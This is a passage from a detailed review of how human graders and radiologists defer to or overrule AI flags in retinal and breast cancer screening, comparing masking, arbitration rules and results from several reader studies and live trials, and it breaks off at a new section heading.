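In the Netherlands, masking had the opposite effect on false positives. Cooper and colleagues cite a study from a region where any disagreement between readers led to a recall, with no arbitrator to overrule a reader's additional suspicions. Masking the second reader there raised false-positive recalls from 2.2% to 2.6% of women, and sensitivity from 75.5% to 83.1%. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, another study of Dutch screening, found that adding a masked second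 reader to a single reader raised recalls from 3.0% to 3.6% and cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 women.

Whether masking raises or lowers specificity therefore depends on the rule for disagreements. In Macdonald's flow diagram for retinal screening, a secondary grader who rejects the AI's flag sends the person straight back to routine screening. Masking should help specificity more there than in English breast screening, where an arbitrator may still recall a woman after the second reader rejects the recall.

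In Scottish breast screening, the second reader starts without seeing the first reader's opinion but may choose to look at it. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 sets of mammograms read by 11 people. Second readers agreed more with colleagues who had more experience than they did than with those who had less. Pairs that agreed more sent fewer cases to arbitration but had no clear difference in recall or cancer detection rates. The records didn't show which second readers had looked at the first opinion, and some pairs had read too few cases for a reliable estimate.

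If standing matters this much between colleagues, deference to an AI will depend on whether graders see it as a senior or a junior colleague. One of the Danish ophthalmologists interviewed by Bach and colleagues compared being corrected by their AI to an executive being lectured by a janitor.

### What the queue gives away

Masking the first reader's decision works fairly well in breast screening because the second reader reviews nearly every case. A grader behind an AI filter sees only the cases selected for review, and selection itself reveals the AI's result. Suppose the AI flags 5,000 of 10,000 people, and the programme adds a random 10% of the unflagged people for quality control. The queue then holds 5,500 people, and a masked grader who assumes that the AI flagged all of them will be right 91% of the time.

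Adding more unflagged people restores some uncertainty but takes graders more time. Bach and colleagues observed that their ophthalmologists spent about 15 seconds per image. At that speed, each added person would take about one minute, because an English set has four photographs.

| Share of unflagged people added | People in the queue | Flagged share of the queue | Grading time |
|---|---|---|---|
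| None | 5,000 | 100% | 83 hours |
| 10% | 5,500 | 91% | 92 hours |
| 25% | 6,250 | 80% | 104 hours |
| 50% | 7,500 | 67% | 125 hours |
| 100% | 10,000 | 50% | 167 hours |

The table follows a simple rule. If the programme adds a share q of the unflagged people to the queue, being in the queue multiplies the odds that the AI flagged someone by 1/q. The odds rise tenfold when q is 10% and double when it is 50%. Graders learn nothing about the AI's result from the queue only when q is 100%, but then they have to grade everyone and the AI saves no grading.

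The problem is smaller for an AI that flags fewer people. If it flagged 1,000 of the 10,000, the usual 10% sample of the rest would add 900, and only 53% of the queue would be flagged. Masking is therefore least effective when the AI wrongly flags many people, which is also when graders' deference to it does the most damage.

Hiding the AI's "disease" label from a grader who understands the queue removes almost no information about disease. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people have referable retinopathy, and the AI flags 950 of them along with 4,050 healthy people. Someone with a visible flag has a 19% chance of disease, and someone in the 10% queue has a 17% chance.

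Masking the label may still remove some of the anchoring, since a label beside a particular eye probably influences a grader more than a fact about the queue as a whole. But the case for masking is stronger for output that differs between flagged people, such as a proposed grade of R2, a high score or a box around a speck. Each could push a grader towards referral, and graders can't infer any of them from the make-up of the queue.

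The extra grading would have some value. Macdonald and colleagues suggest raising the 10% sample, temporarily or permanently, as a safety measure, much as the programme does for trainee graders. In the example, the AI misses 50 people with disease. A 10% sample would contain about five of them and a 50% sample about 25.

A larger sample would also send more healthy people to graders, who sometimes make mistakes. Raising it from 10% to 50% adds 2,000 unflagged people, nearly all healthy. If graders wrongly called 5% of them referable, about 100 more people would go to arbitration, and some would be referred unnecessarily. A programme that enlarged the sample to protect specificity would have to subtract these needless referrals from its gains.

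### What masked graders lose

Hiding the AI's result from graders also withholds correct advice. In the brain-scan experiment by Kim and colleagues, seeing the AI's marks raised radiologists' sensitivity from 88% to 97% with no overall change in specificity, and cut average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds. The marks help because aneurysms are small and easy to overlook, as are small vessel bulges in the retina.

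In a mammography study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, seeing the AI's result raised trainees' sensitivity without lowering their specificity. Junior residents' sensitivity rose from 56.9% to 61.6% and their specificity from 94.6% to 96.3%. Senior residents' sensitivity rose from 55.4% to 64.1%, while their specificity stayed at 96.7%. Consultants showed no statistically significant change. Hiding the AI's result would have deprived trainees of more help than consultants, although in Kim's study the inexperienced radiologists were also the ones misled by false marks.

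The evidence from lung screening is less favourable to showing radiologists the AI's output. In the studies that Geppert and colleagues reviewed, doing so raised sensitivity for nodules that needed action by 5 to 20 percentage points and lowered specificity by 3 to 7 points. The reviewers judged every study to be at high risk of bias. Still, a loss of specificity that large would matter a great deal in a national programme, and it would be too optimistic to argue against masking from the Singapore results alone.

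In retinal screening, the danger of masking depends on what happens when the grader and the AI disagree. Suppose the AI correctly flags a person with R2, but the masked grader overlooks the haemorrhages. That person goes undiagnosed under Macdonald's flow diagram, whereas the external review's version lets an arbitrator look again. With an arbitrator, masking the grader would reduce sensitivity less, but the arbitrator would have more work and might anchor on the AI's result, as an unmasked grader might.

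A delay could preserve the AI's help in a similar way, provided graders were willing to use it, as Fogliato's radiologists mostly weren't.

### What ophthalmologists made of the remedies

Bach and colleagues asked six ophthalmologists in Aalborg about a prototype that combined three ways of reducing anchoring. The doctors already used an AI that outlined small bulges and haemorrhages and gave each image a green, yellow or red label.

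With "hear the story first", the doctor saw only the original images until they had entered an assessment. With "decision justification", a doctor who found something abnormal had to write down the reasons before the AI's result appeared. If the doctor found nothing but the AI had found something, "consider the opposite" showed the doctor the AI's marks as a prompt to look again.

Four of the six thought that "consider the opposite" would do most to stop them missing important details. But it would tend to lower specificity, because the prompt appears just after a doctor has cleared someone whom the AI flagged. When the flag is false, the prompt encourages the doctor to reverse a correct decision. Asking doctors to write down reasons for an abnormal finding would protect specificity better, because it makes them pause before accepting a flag. In the prototype, though, doctors gave those reasons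 before seeing the AI's answer, so this step would not have tested whether they were deferring to it.

The doctors objected mainly to the extra time. Two used the colours to move quickly through healthy patients, and one of them said that without the labels she would have to analyse every image as new. Another said that writing justifications would prolong the work. Several were indifferent to losing the labels, because they ignored the AI or looked at it only after examining the images themselves. Three doubted that their diagnoses could become more accurate. The other three expected an improvement but thought they would work less efficiently, and one called the prototype the optimal method "if I had all the time in the world".

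Hiding the AI's result could still slow graders down, even though Fogliato found that answering first took no longer. The veterinary radiologists in that study had to answer the same 33 questions with or without the AI, while the Danish doctors used the AI to skim. When all of a patient's images were labelled green, the Danish doctors spent about 5 seconds on each image instead of 15. With ten images per patient, hiding the labels would add more than a minute and a half for each healthy person.

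In an AI-first pathway, most people the AI doesn't flag would never reach a grader, so hiding the AI's result would add much less grading time. It would add more if the programme put unflagged people in the queue to stop graders from assuming that everyone in it had been flagged, because graders who couldn't see the result couldn't skim the unflagged cases.

These were opinions about a prototype that the doctors had tried for under an hour, and the researchers didn't measure whether it reduced anchoring. They recommend using such measures periodically, partly so that doctors feel less scrutinised. If the programme hid the AI's result in randomly chosen cases, it could also estimate its graders' deference rate by comparing how often they cleared the AI's false positives with and without the result in view. To know which flags were false, it would need a reliable check on the people graders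 cleared as well as those they referred.

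## Reader studies that rebuild the whole pathway

Two breast-screening studies from 2026 used old mammograms from women whose later health was on record, so the researchers knew which flags were false. Both studies followed every case to a final decision, so they measured pathway specificity. Most of the experiments described so far measured individual readers.

The two studies' results conflict. In one, specificity was about four percentage points lower when an AI read first than when a radiologist did. In the other, an AI replaced one of two human readers, and specificity was slightly higher after pairs of readers arbitrated.

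### One radiologist after an AI or a colleague

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI acted as first readers and put boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then read all 220 women's mammograms with a first reader's boxes on the screen. They could keep, dismiss or add boxes, and their decision was final.

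For each second reader and each woman, the researchers randomly chose whether the boxes came from the AI or from one of the five radiologists. They separately randomised whether the second reader learned the source. They had set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' average sensitivity. The results count each breast separately.

| First reader | First reader's specificity | Final specificity | First reader's sensitivity | Final sensitivity |
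|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 71.5% | 79.5% | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 83.6% | 84.3% | 90.7% |

The AI-first pathway did worse on both final measures. Sossavi and colleagues reweighted the results to a population in which 0.6% have cancer. They estimated recall rates of 20.8% when the AI read first and 16.8% when a radiologist did, a difference of 40 recalls per 1,000 screens. Both rates are several times higher than the roughly 4% in English breast screening. The second readers had no earlier mammograms, and cancer was very common in the set, so the gap between the two pathways is more informative than either rate.

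The paper's results section gives the AI's own specificity as 71.5%, which is 13 points lower than the radiologists' 84.5%. The abstract wrongly gives the AI's specificity as 79.5%, which makes the gap look like five points. That figure is the specificity of the final decision, after second readers had corrected some of the AI's mistakes.

### Better corrections, worse result

Second readers nevertheless handled the AI's errors better than their colleagues' errors. When Sossavi and colleagues compared cases in which the AI and a human first reader were equally right or equally wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI's read. They attribute most of this advantage to second readers clearing the AI's false positives.

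Both findings can be true because the AI made so many more mistakes to begin with. These are the published specificities converted into counts for 1,000 breasts without cancer:

| First reader | Wrongly flagged by the first reader | Wrongly flagged in the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 285 | 205 |
| Radiologist | 155 | 164 |

Second readers reduced the number of false positives by 80 when they read after the AI, but added slightly more than they removed when they read after a radiologist. Although they corrected an unusually large share of the AI's errors, they would have had to reduce its false positives by 121 to bring the AI-first pathway down to 164.

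The doubled odds are weaker evidence of scepticism towards AI than they seem, because the AI and the radiologists made their mistakes on different images. Of the AI's 304 false marks, 33 surrounded large, harmless calcifications, and 23 surrounded tissue in which two radiologists could find nothing abnormal. A radiologist who wrongly flags a breast has usually seen something that would worry a colleague too, so a second reader may find a radiologist's false positives more convincing than the AI's.

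The second readers cleared 29 of 46 false flags on large calcifications (63%), 81 of 177 on tiny calcifications (46%) and 9 of 42 on harmless masses (21%). Their caution about masses was reasonable, because most of the cancers in the set appeared as masses. Since the clearance rate depends on what the AI tends to flag by mistake, two products with the same specificity could lead to different numbers of needless recalls.

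In a table of all 1,760 final decisions, first readers (AI and human combined) had wrongly flagged 394 breasts. Second readers cleared 193 of these and left 201, just over half, flagged. They also wrongly flagged 55 of the 998 healthy breasts that first readers had correctly passed.

These counts don't match the published figures for the first readers. If the AI and the radiologists each read half of the healthy breasts, specificities of 71.5% and 84.5% would produce about 306 false positives, not 394. The final specificities agree with the table, so the difference between 79.5% and 83.6% at the end of the pathway is more reliable than the size of the improvement that second readers made.

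Nor do the counts reveal how much of the survival was deference, because the four radiologists never judged the same images without any boxes.

### Telling readers that the AI read first

Randomising disclosure avoids comparing different mistakes. Second readers corrected the first reader in 13.6% of cases when they did not know the source and in 19.1% when they did. The abstract describes this as the effect of learning that the first reader was an AI, while the results section refers more generally to knowing the first reader's identity. The reported test statistic supports the abstract's description. It is consistent with 60 and 84 corrections in two groups of 440 decisions, and 440 decisions would follow an AI reading in each disclosure group.

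Those percentages are shares of all decisions, including the many with nothing to correct, so they are lower than the share of errors that second readers fixed. Across the whole study, second readers fixed 213 of 446 errors (48%), and 193 of those corrections cleared false positives. Disclosure increased the number of corrections by 40%, from 60 to 84.

In the earlier experiment with labelled X-ray advice, the label barely changed how physicians rated the advice, but here it changed decisions. One likely reason is that Sossavi and colleagues gave the second readers a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures. Radiologists who know that the AI often marks harmless calcifications can use that knowledge only if they know the AI drew the box.

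This is a reason not to mask the source while leaving the result in view, because the reader loses a reason to doubt the result. The true effect of disclosure could be even larger. The researchers drew all the boxes in the same style to hide their origin, but readers may have guessed that a box around plainly normal tissue came from the AI.

More corrections could simply mean that readers were more willing to dismiss whatever the AI flagged. The missed cancers provide a rough check on this. Second readers dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI and mostly for small masses or faint asymmetries. Seven dismissals happened with disclosure and six without, so there is no sign that the label made readers reject more of the AI's correct flags, although 13 cases are too few to reveal a modest effect.

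The dismissals still lowered final sensitivity by about seven points, because second readers rejected 13 correct AI flags in about 184 decisions on breasts with cancer. Without those dismissals, the AI-first pathway would have found about 92% of the cancers, close to the 90.7% found when a radiologist read first. The second readers rejected none of their colleagues' correct flags.

The four second readers had 3 to 18 years' experience, and two had never used the product at work. With so few readers, one unusually sceptical radiologist could account for much of the disclosure effect.

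### Pairs of arbitrators and an AI second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, rebuilt the pathway on a much larger scale. They took the records of 50,000 women from two NHS screening centres in London and kept 45,602 after exclusions, mainly of women whose images the AI could not process. With at least three years of follow-up, they could count cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next round as well as those found at the time.

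The human arm used the original decisions of two human readers for each woman. In the AI arm, Google's mammography AI replaced the second reader. The researchers then applied each centre's arbitration rule. Centre 1 arbitrated only when the two readers disagreed, while centre 2 arbitrated whenever at least one reader recommended recall. This produced 8,732 cases for arbitration, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, decided them all.

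| Centre | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 93.6% | 96.4% | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| Centre 2 | 88.8% | 96.6% | 86.5% | 96.6% |
| Both | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The "before" figures count a woman as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her, so the 88.2% specificity reflects both readers' decisions. The AI alone wrongly flagged 3,124 of the 44,879 women without cancer, a specificity of about 93%.

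Before arbitration, specificity was about three points lower in the AI arm. After arbitration, it was 0.3 points higher (confidence interval 0.0 to 0.6), which is hard to reconcile with any meaningful loss of specificity. This result is much stronger than the study's formal test required, since the test would have accepted a loss of up to five points.

Human arbitration overturned 2,307 (74%) of the AI's 3,124 false positives. The pairs were not masked, but they looked at the current mammograms, and earlier ones where available, before the AI's boxes and the human reader's notes appeared together. They did not have to record a provisional decision, so this was a weaker safeguard than the delayed results tested by Fogliato and colleagues.

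The 74% already includes any anchoring on the AI's boxes, and again there was no reading without them to compare it with.

Centre 2 offers a partial comparison, because every proposed recall there went to a pair in both arms. The specificities in the table imply that arbitration removed about 70% of the false positives in the human arm and 75% in the AI arm, so the readers were evidently willing to overrule the AI. The AI's extra flags may also have been easier to reject, as some were in Strasbourg, where Sossavi's team is based.

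The readers seem to have trusted the AI moderately. They had trained on 100 cases that showed the AI's decision beside the correct answer, so they had seen it fail. Of the 21 who completed a survey afterwards, 15 "somewhat trusted" the AI and only five trusted it more. Twelve considered it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications.

### The cancers that arbitrators overruled

The pairs also overruled the AI for 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, another 28 were diagnosed between screenings, and 52 were found at the next round. For every 25 healthy women whom arbitration spared a recall, the pairs overruled the AI for about one woman with cancer.

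Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancer early. Before arbitration, 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings were flagged in the AI arm, compared with 15% in the human arm. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%.

The AI had not always flagged these women for the right reason. For the 84 whose cancer had a recorded location, Warren and colleagues compared that location with the AI's boxes:

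- In 24 women, the boxes marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, they marked the cancer along with other areas.
- In four women with more than one cancer, they marked one and missed another.
- In 36, they missed the cancer altogether.

In that last group, the readers may have been right to reject what the AI marked. A recall might still have led to the cancer being found, since clinics usually take further images, but partly by luck.

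Earlier mammograms probably contributed to both kinds of overruling. About three-quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with half of all the women arbitrated in the AI arm. The AI did not analyse earlier images, but readers could compare them with the new ones. An area that has looked the same for three years is more likely to be harmless, so the comparison gave readers a sound reason to clear the AI's false positives. It can also falsely reassure readers when a cancer grows slowly.

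In Google's summary of the research, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) call for work on building experts' trust and making the AI's results easier to explain. Greater trust might have kept some of the 93 cancers from being missed, but it would also have put at risk some of the 2,307 correct clearances, which depended on people being willing to disagree with the AI. Better explanations would help specificity only if they made false flags easier to recognise, and the heatmap experiments give little reason to expect that.

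### Why the AI created more arbitration

The safeguard required many more arbitration decisions, especially at centre 1.

| Centre | Cases sent to arbitration | Human arm | AI arm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | Disagreements only | 891 | 2,158 | 142% |
| Centre 2 | Every proposed recall | 2,558 | 3,125 | 22% |

For every 1,000 women screened, that is 55 more arbitrations at centre 1 and 25 more at centre 2. The increases differ because the two centres had different rules for arbitration. At centre 2, a woman the first reader wanted to recall went to arbitration whatever the AI's result, so only women flagged by the AI alone could add to the total. At centre 1, the AI could also add an arbitration by failing to flag a woman the first reader wanted to recall.

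The original human second readers at centre 1 had rarely created such disagreements, perhaps partly because they could see the first reader's decision. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same AI, records that second readers at both centres had this access. Cooper and colleagues found that unmasked second readers tend to copy a colleague's recall, and at a centre like this one, that agreement keeps the case out of arbitration. The AI cannot copy the first reader's decision because it has no access to it.

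A rough estimate from the published rates is that about 750 women in the human arm at centre 1 skipped arbitration and went straight to the clinic because both readers agreed to recall them. In the AI arm, about 360 women skipped arbitration. The AI arm therefore sent far more of its proposed recalls to arbitration, and its specificity was 0.7 points higher than the human arm's. At centre 2, where both arms sent every proposed recall to arbitration, the difference in specificity was zero.

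This pattern suggests that at least some of the AI arm's advantage came from the extra arbitration rather than the AI's accuracy. A centre could try to get the same benefit without AI by masking its human second readers or by arbitrating every recall.

### What the safeguard costs

Replacing the second reader with AI halves the number of ordinary readings, which frees time for arbitration. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2 if one arbitration takes as long as five single readings. Applying that assumption directly to their counts gives a smaller saving, about a third at each centre. Kelly and colleagues used the same ratio for five screening services and estimated a saving of 32%, after allowing for women whose images the AI could not read.

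Some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration. In those services, halving the readings may free radiographers while adding arbitration work for a smaller group of senior staff. Of the 8,732 arbitrated cases, 8,148 (93%) were women without cancer.

The readers in the study worked through batches of ten cases outside their normal hours and had time to look properly. A weekly arbitration list that has more than doubled is a heavier load, and the study did not test whether the 74% clearance rate would hold under it.

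The load also depends on the AI's threshold. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI at the same two services in 2023 and 2024 without letting it affect anyone's care. They had chosen its initial thresholds using images from around 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team adjusted the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

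Most of those extra flags would have gone to arbitration in a live service. Newer mammography machines were among the likely causes, so an AI that is highly specific when a programme adopts it may not stay that way.

### Why only one pathway lost specificity

The two studies differ in almost every feature that could affect the result. Final specificity is per breast in Sossavi's study and per woman in Warren's.

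| Feature | Sossavi and colleagues | Warren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 85 of 220 | 723 of 45,602 |
| AI's role | First reader | Second reader, after a person |
| AI's own specificity | 71.5% | About 93% |
| Who handled its flags | One radiologist | Two readers together |
| Other opinion available | None | First human reader's |
| Earlier mammograms | Not shown | Shown where available |
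| False positives cleared | 49%, AI and human pooled | 74%, AI only |
| Final specificity with AI | 79.5% | 96.8% |
| Final specificity without AI | 83.6% | 96.5% |

The AI's own specificity probably matters most. The clearance formula gives about 145 false positives per 1,000 healthy cases for an AI with 71.5% specificity and a clearance rate of 49%. Raising the clearance rate to 74% would cut that to about 75, while raising the AI's specificity to 93% instead would cut it to about 36. These figures are rough because they mix per-breast and per-woman data and ignore new errors by human readers, but they suggest that better arbitration alone could not have raised specificity in Sossavi's study to the level of the pathway in Warren's.

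The gap in specificity between the AI and the people it replaced was also much smaller in London. Across the five services in the companion study, Google's AI had a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for first human readers, so arbitrators had only a modest number of extra false positives to remove. In Sossavi's study, the AI was 13 points less specific than the average radiologist, and one second reader had to make up the whole difference.

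The human opinion beside the AI's result may have made the AI's false flags easier to reject. When only the AI flagged a healthy woman in London, the pair also saw that a colleague had decided against recalling her. That colleague had read her mammogram years earlier, without seeing anything from the AI. Readers inclined to anchor therefore had two conflicting opinions to anchor on, and the colleague's was correct. The second readers in Sossavi's study saw only one set of boxes, with no other opinion to compare it with.

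The proportion of cancers probably had an effect in the same direction. Almost four in ten women in Sossavi's set had cancer, and experience with other enriched sets suggests that readers recall more readily as they notice such a high proportion. Readers in the London study arbitrated mostly healthy women, as a real panel would, and could also check earlier mammograms. Neither study varied these conditions separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. Employees of the AI's manufacturer co-wrote both papers, though the results favoured the product in only one.

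The English proposal to replace the primary retinal grader with AI is structured more like Sossavi's pathway than Warren's, although a referral outcome grader would still check the proposed referrals. Warren's finding that specificity held up depends on an independent human reading of every case, which an AI-first design drops to save work.

England's EDITH trial, launched in November 2026, will test arbitration in live breast screening on a larger scale. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists three randomised arms: AI in place of the second reader, AI for triage, and the current system of two human readers. Final decisions will be made through standard human arbitration,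 according to the University of Warwick. O'Hare's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports that Fiona Gilbert, who helps lead the trial and co-wrote Warren's paper, expects the London results to guide how the trial handles women whom the AI flags and a human reader would clear.

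## What readers do with AI flags in live breast screening

The arbitrators who worked for Warren and colleagues read mammograms from years earlier, so their decisions could not send a woman to a clinic. Readers in Sweden, Scotland and Germany have made the same kind of decision about women who were waiting for their results. Live screening provides more realistic evidence, but clinics examine only the women whom readers recall. When readers dismiss a correct flag, nobody knows until the cancer is found later.

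### Three readers in Stockholm

The ScreenTrustCAD trial followed 54,991 women who attended screening in Stockholm between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and a commercial AI read every mammogram separately. A flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (*Radiology*), Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues sorted the outcomes by which of the three had flagged the case. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

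| Who flagged the mammogram | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancer among those recalled | Known cancers per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 97 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 283 |

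In the first two rows, one reader flagged the mammogram and the other two passed it. The panels recalled women three times as often when the flag came from a radiologist as when it came from the AI, yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. The next two rows show the same pattern. Dembrower and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists relied less on the software's flags than on a colleague's. For invasive cancers alone, Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* also gives a higher predictive value for AI-only flags (13%) than for flags from one radiologist (about 3%).

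The AI-only flags led to only 67 needless recalls, out of more than 1,100 in the trial, and lowered specificity by about 0.1 percentage points. If every woman the panels cleared was healthy, the AI wrongly flagged about 2,785 women, alone or alongside a radiologist, and the panels cleared 82% of them, compared with 74% for the London arbitrators.

### What the 22% cannot prove

The 22% predictive value is not enough to judge whether the panels should have recalled more of the women whom only the AI flagged. It covers only the 86 women they recalled, not the other 1,800. The predictive value would be 22% whether the panels missed no cancers among those 1,800 women or missed 60, which would be three-quarters of the cancers in the whole group.

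Comparing it with the 3.4% doesn't show whether panels distrusted the AI, because both figures are averages. Suppose the panels recall any woman whose chance of cancer looks higher than 2%, whether the AI or a radiologist flagged her. If most of the AI's flags are plainly harmless calcifications and a few are alarming masses, few of the women it flags will be recalled, and many of those will have cancer. If the radiologists' flags cluster just above 2%, many of the women they flag will be recalled, and few of those will have cancer. The same threshold can therefore produce both figures. To show that panels distrusted the AI, researchers would have to compare borderline women, meaning the least worrying of those recalled and the most worrying of those sent home.

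The images may also have differed. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Dembrower's team accepts that mammograms flagged only by the AI may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. Two radiologists had already read each of these mammograms without flagging it, and their colleagues on the panel would often have seen nothing more.

Symptoms could have contributed too. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a trial in southern Sweden where readers recalled 440 women whose AI score was below the maximum. They recalled 114 of them because the women had reported symptoms, such as a lump. If Stockholm's readers did the same, some of the radiologists' flags had little to do with the image, and a panel would have recalled those women whatever it thought of the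 AI.

Dembrower's team plans to count the cancers that appear before the next screening round to find out how many of the dismissed flags were correct.

The Stockholm trial already shows one kind of under-use of the AI, because the clinic established which recalled women had cancer. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, the panels recalled 360 women, of whom nine had cancer. The other 351 recalls were needless. They made up nearly a third of the trial's total and were five times as many as came from AI-only flags. Panels that gave more weight to the missing AI flag could have spared many of these women, but might have missed some of the nine cancers. Ignoring the AI probably reduced specificity more than deferring to it did.

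### Extra reviews in Aberdeen

In GEMINI, an evaluation in the NHS breast screening service in Aberdeen, readers saw the AI's flags only after the routine decision. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women. Two readers examined each woman's images as usual, with a third for disagreements, and none of them could see the AI's results. If they decided not to recall a woman the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her images again with the AI's outlines on them. In these 1,345 extra reviews, the senior readers recalled 55 women (4.1%), 11 of whom had cancer.

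The reviewers were told to recall women even for subtle changes, so their instructions do not explain the low recall rate. They decided 63% of the cases within 30 seconds and recalled fewer than 1% of those women, compared with 31% of the women whose reviews took more than two minutes, presumably because worrying images take longer to assess. In 54% of the dismissals, they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms, a comparison the AI could not make. In another 30%, the outlined area looked benign.

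An arbitrator in the routine pathway had already reviewed four of the 11 cancers and decided not to recall the women. The AI's outline may have changed the outcome, or another review by senior readers may have been enough. GEMINI had no comparison group of women who received an extra review without the AI.

The 44 needless recalls lowered specificity by about 0.4 percentage points. A stricter threshold would have reduced the number of reviews more than the number of needless recalls. With the vendor's next setting, the readers would have reviewed 896 women instead of 1,345, recalled 45 of them and found 10 of the 11 cancers.

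### Two German results that differ

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, February 2026), a German study, is less reassuring. It added an AI to the usual two readers for 15,356 women at one screening unit. The radiologists first read without the AI's results but could see them at the consensus conference, where two readers and a programme director made the decision.

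*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a much larger German study at 12 screening sites. The software showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious, and only if the AI had classified it as highly suspicious. The radiologist could reject the alert or accept it, and accepted cases went to a consensus conference.

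The table compares the four studies. The figures for Lehnen's study are the results of double reading plus AI minus those of double reading alone.

| Study | AI flags reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 3.5 |
| de Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 4.0 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 13.9 |
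| Eisemann and colleagues | 2,233 | 541 (24.2%) | 204 | 1.7 |

Lehnen's conference recalled AI-only flags nearly four times as often as the Stockholm panels did, although known cancers were about equally common among the flags (12 and 10 per 1,000). These recalls lowered specificity by about 0.9 percentage points. The difference in recall may arise partly because the German unit recalls more women anyway (4.5% before the AI added any, compared with about 2.5% in the whole Stockholm trial). Lehnen and colleagues also say they cannot rule out that the AI's score influenced the conference. The conference did not approve referrals automatically, though, since it recalled only 49% of the cases that radiologists had referred.

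PRAIM's alerts appeared for fewer than 1% of the women in its AI group and were right far more often. Radiologists accepted 48% of them. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that triggered the alert, compared with 30 seconds on those the AI had not classified either way. The second reader may have flagged some of these women independently, so the alerts did not necessarily cause all 204 diagnoses or all 337 needless recalls.

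In PRAIM, as in Stockholm, radiologists overruled negative AI results. They recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. The other 1,885 were recalled needlessly, again more than five times the number recalled needlessly after accepted alerts.

### Readers who saw the score first

In all these designs, at least one person read the mammogram before seeing the AI's result. MASAI, the southern Swedish trial, instead gave readers the AI's risk score from the start. It is the strongest test of the whole arrangement because it randomised more than 105,000 women. Half had standard double reading without AI. In the other half, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two radiologists read those that scored 10. Readers looked at the images before turning on the AI's marks, which were available only for scores of 8 and above.

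Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the recalls for the full trial, which had about 53,000 women in each group. Readers with AI recalled 1,110 women and found 338 cancers, while readers without it recalled 1,027 and found 262. That leaves 772 false positives with AI and 765 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives false-positive rates of 1.5% and 1.4%, but nearly all of that difference is due to rounding. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.91 to 1.11,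 so an increase of more than about 1.6 false positives per 1,000 women is unlikely.

Among the first 80,000 women, reported in an earlier analysis, the AI marked roughly the most suspicious 1% as "extra high risk". Readers were instructed to recall these women unless the flag was an obvious false positive. They recalled 189 of the 490 women flagged and turned down the other 61% of the flags. Of the women recalled, 136 had cancer. Either most of the rejected flags were obvious mistakes, or the radiologists used more discretion than the protocol allowed.

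Readers cleared about 92% of the women who had an AI score of 10 but no cancer diagnosis. Roughly two-thirds of the needless recalls in the AI group were of women with lower scores, which gave readers no strong reason to recall them.

### What an unchanged false-positive rate can hide

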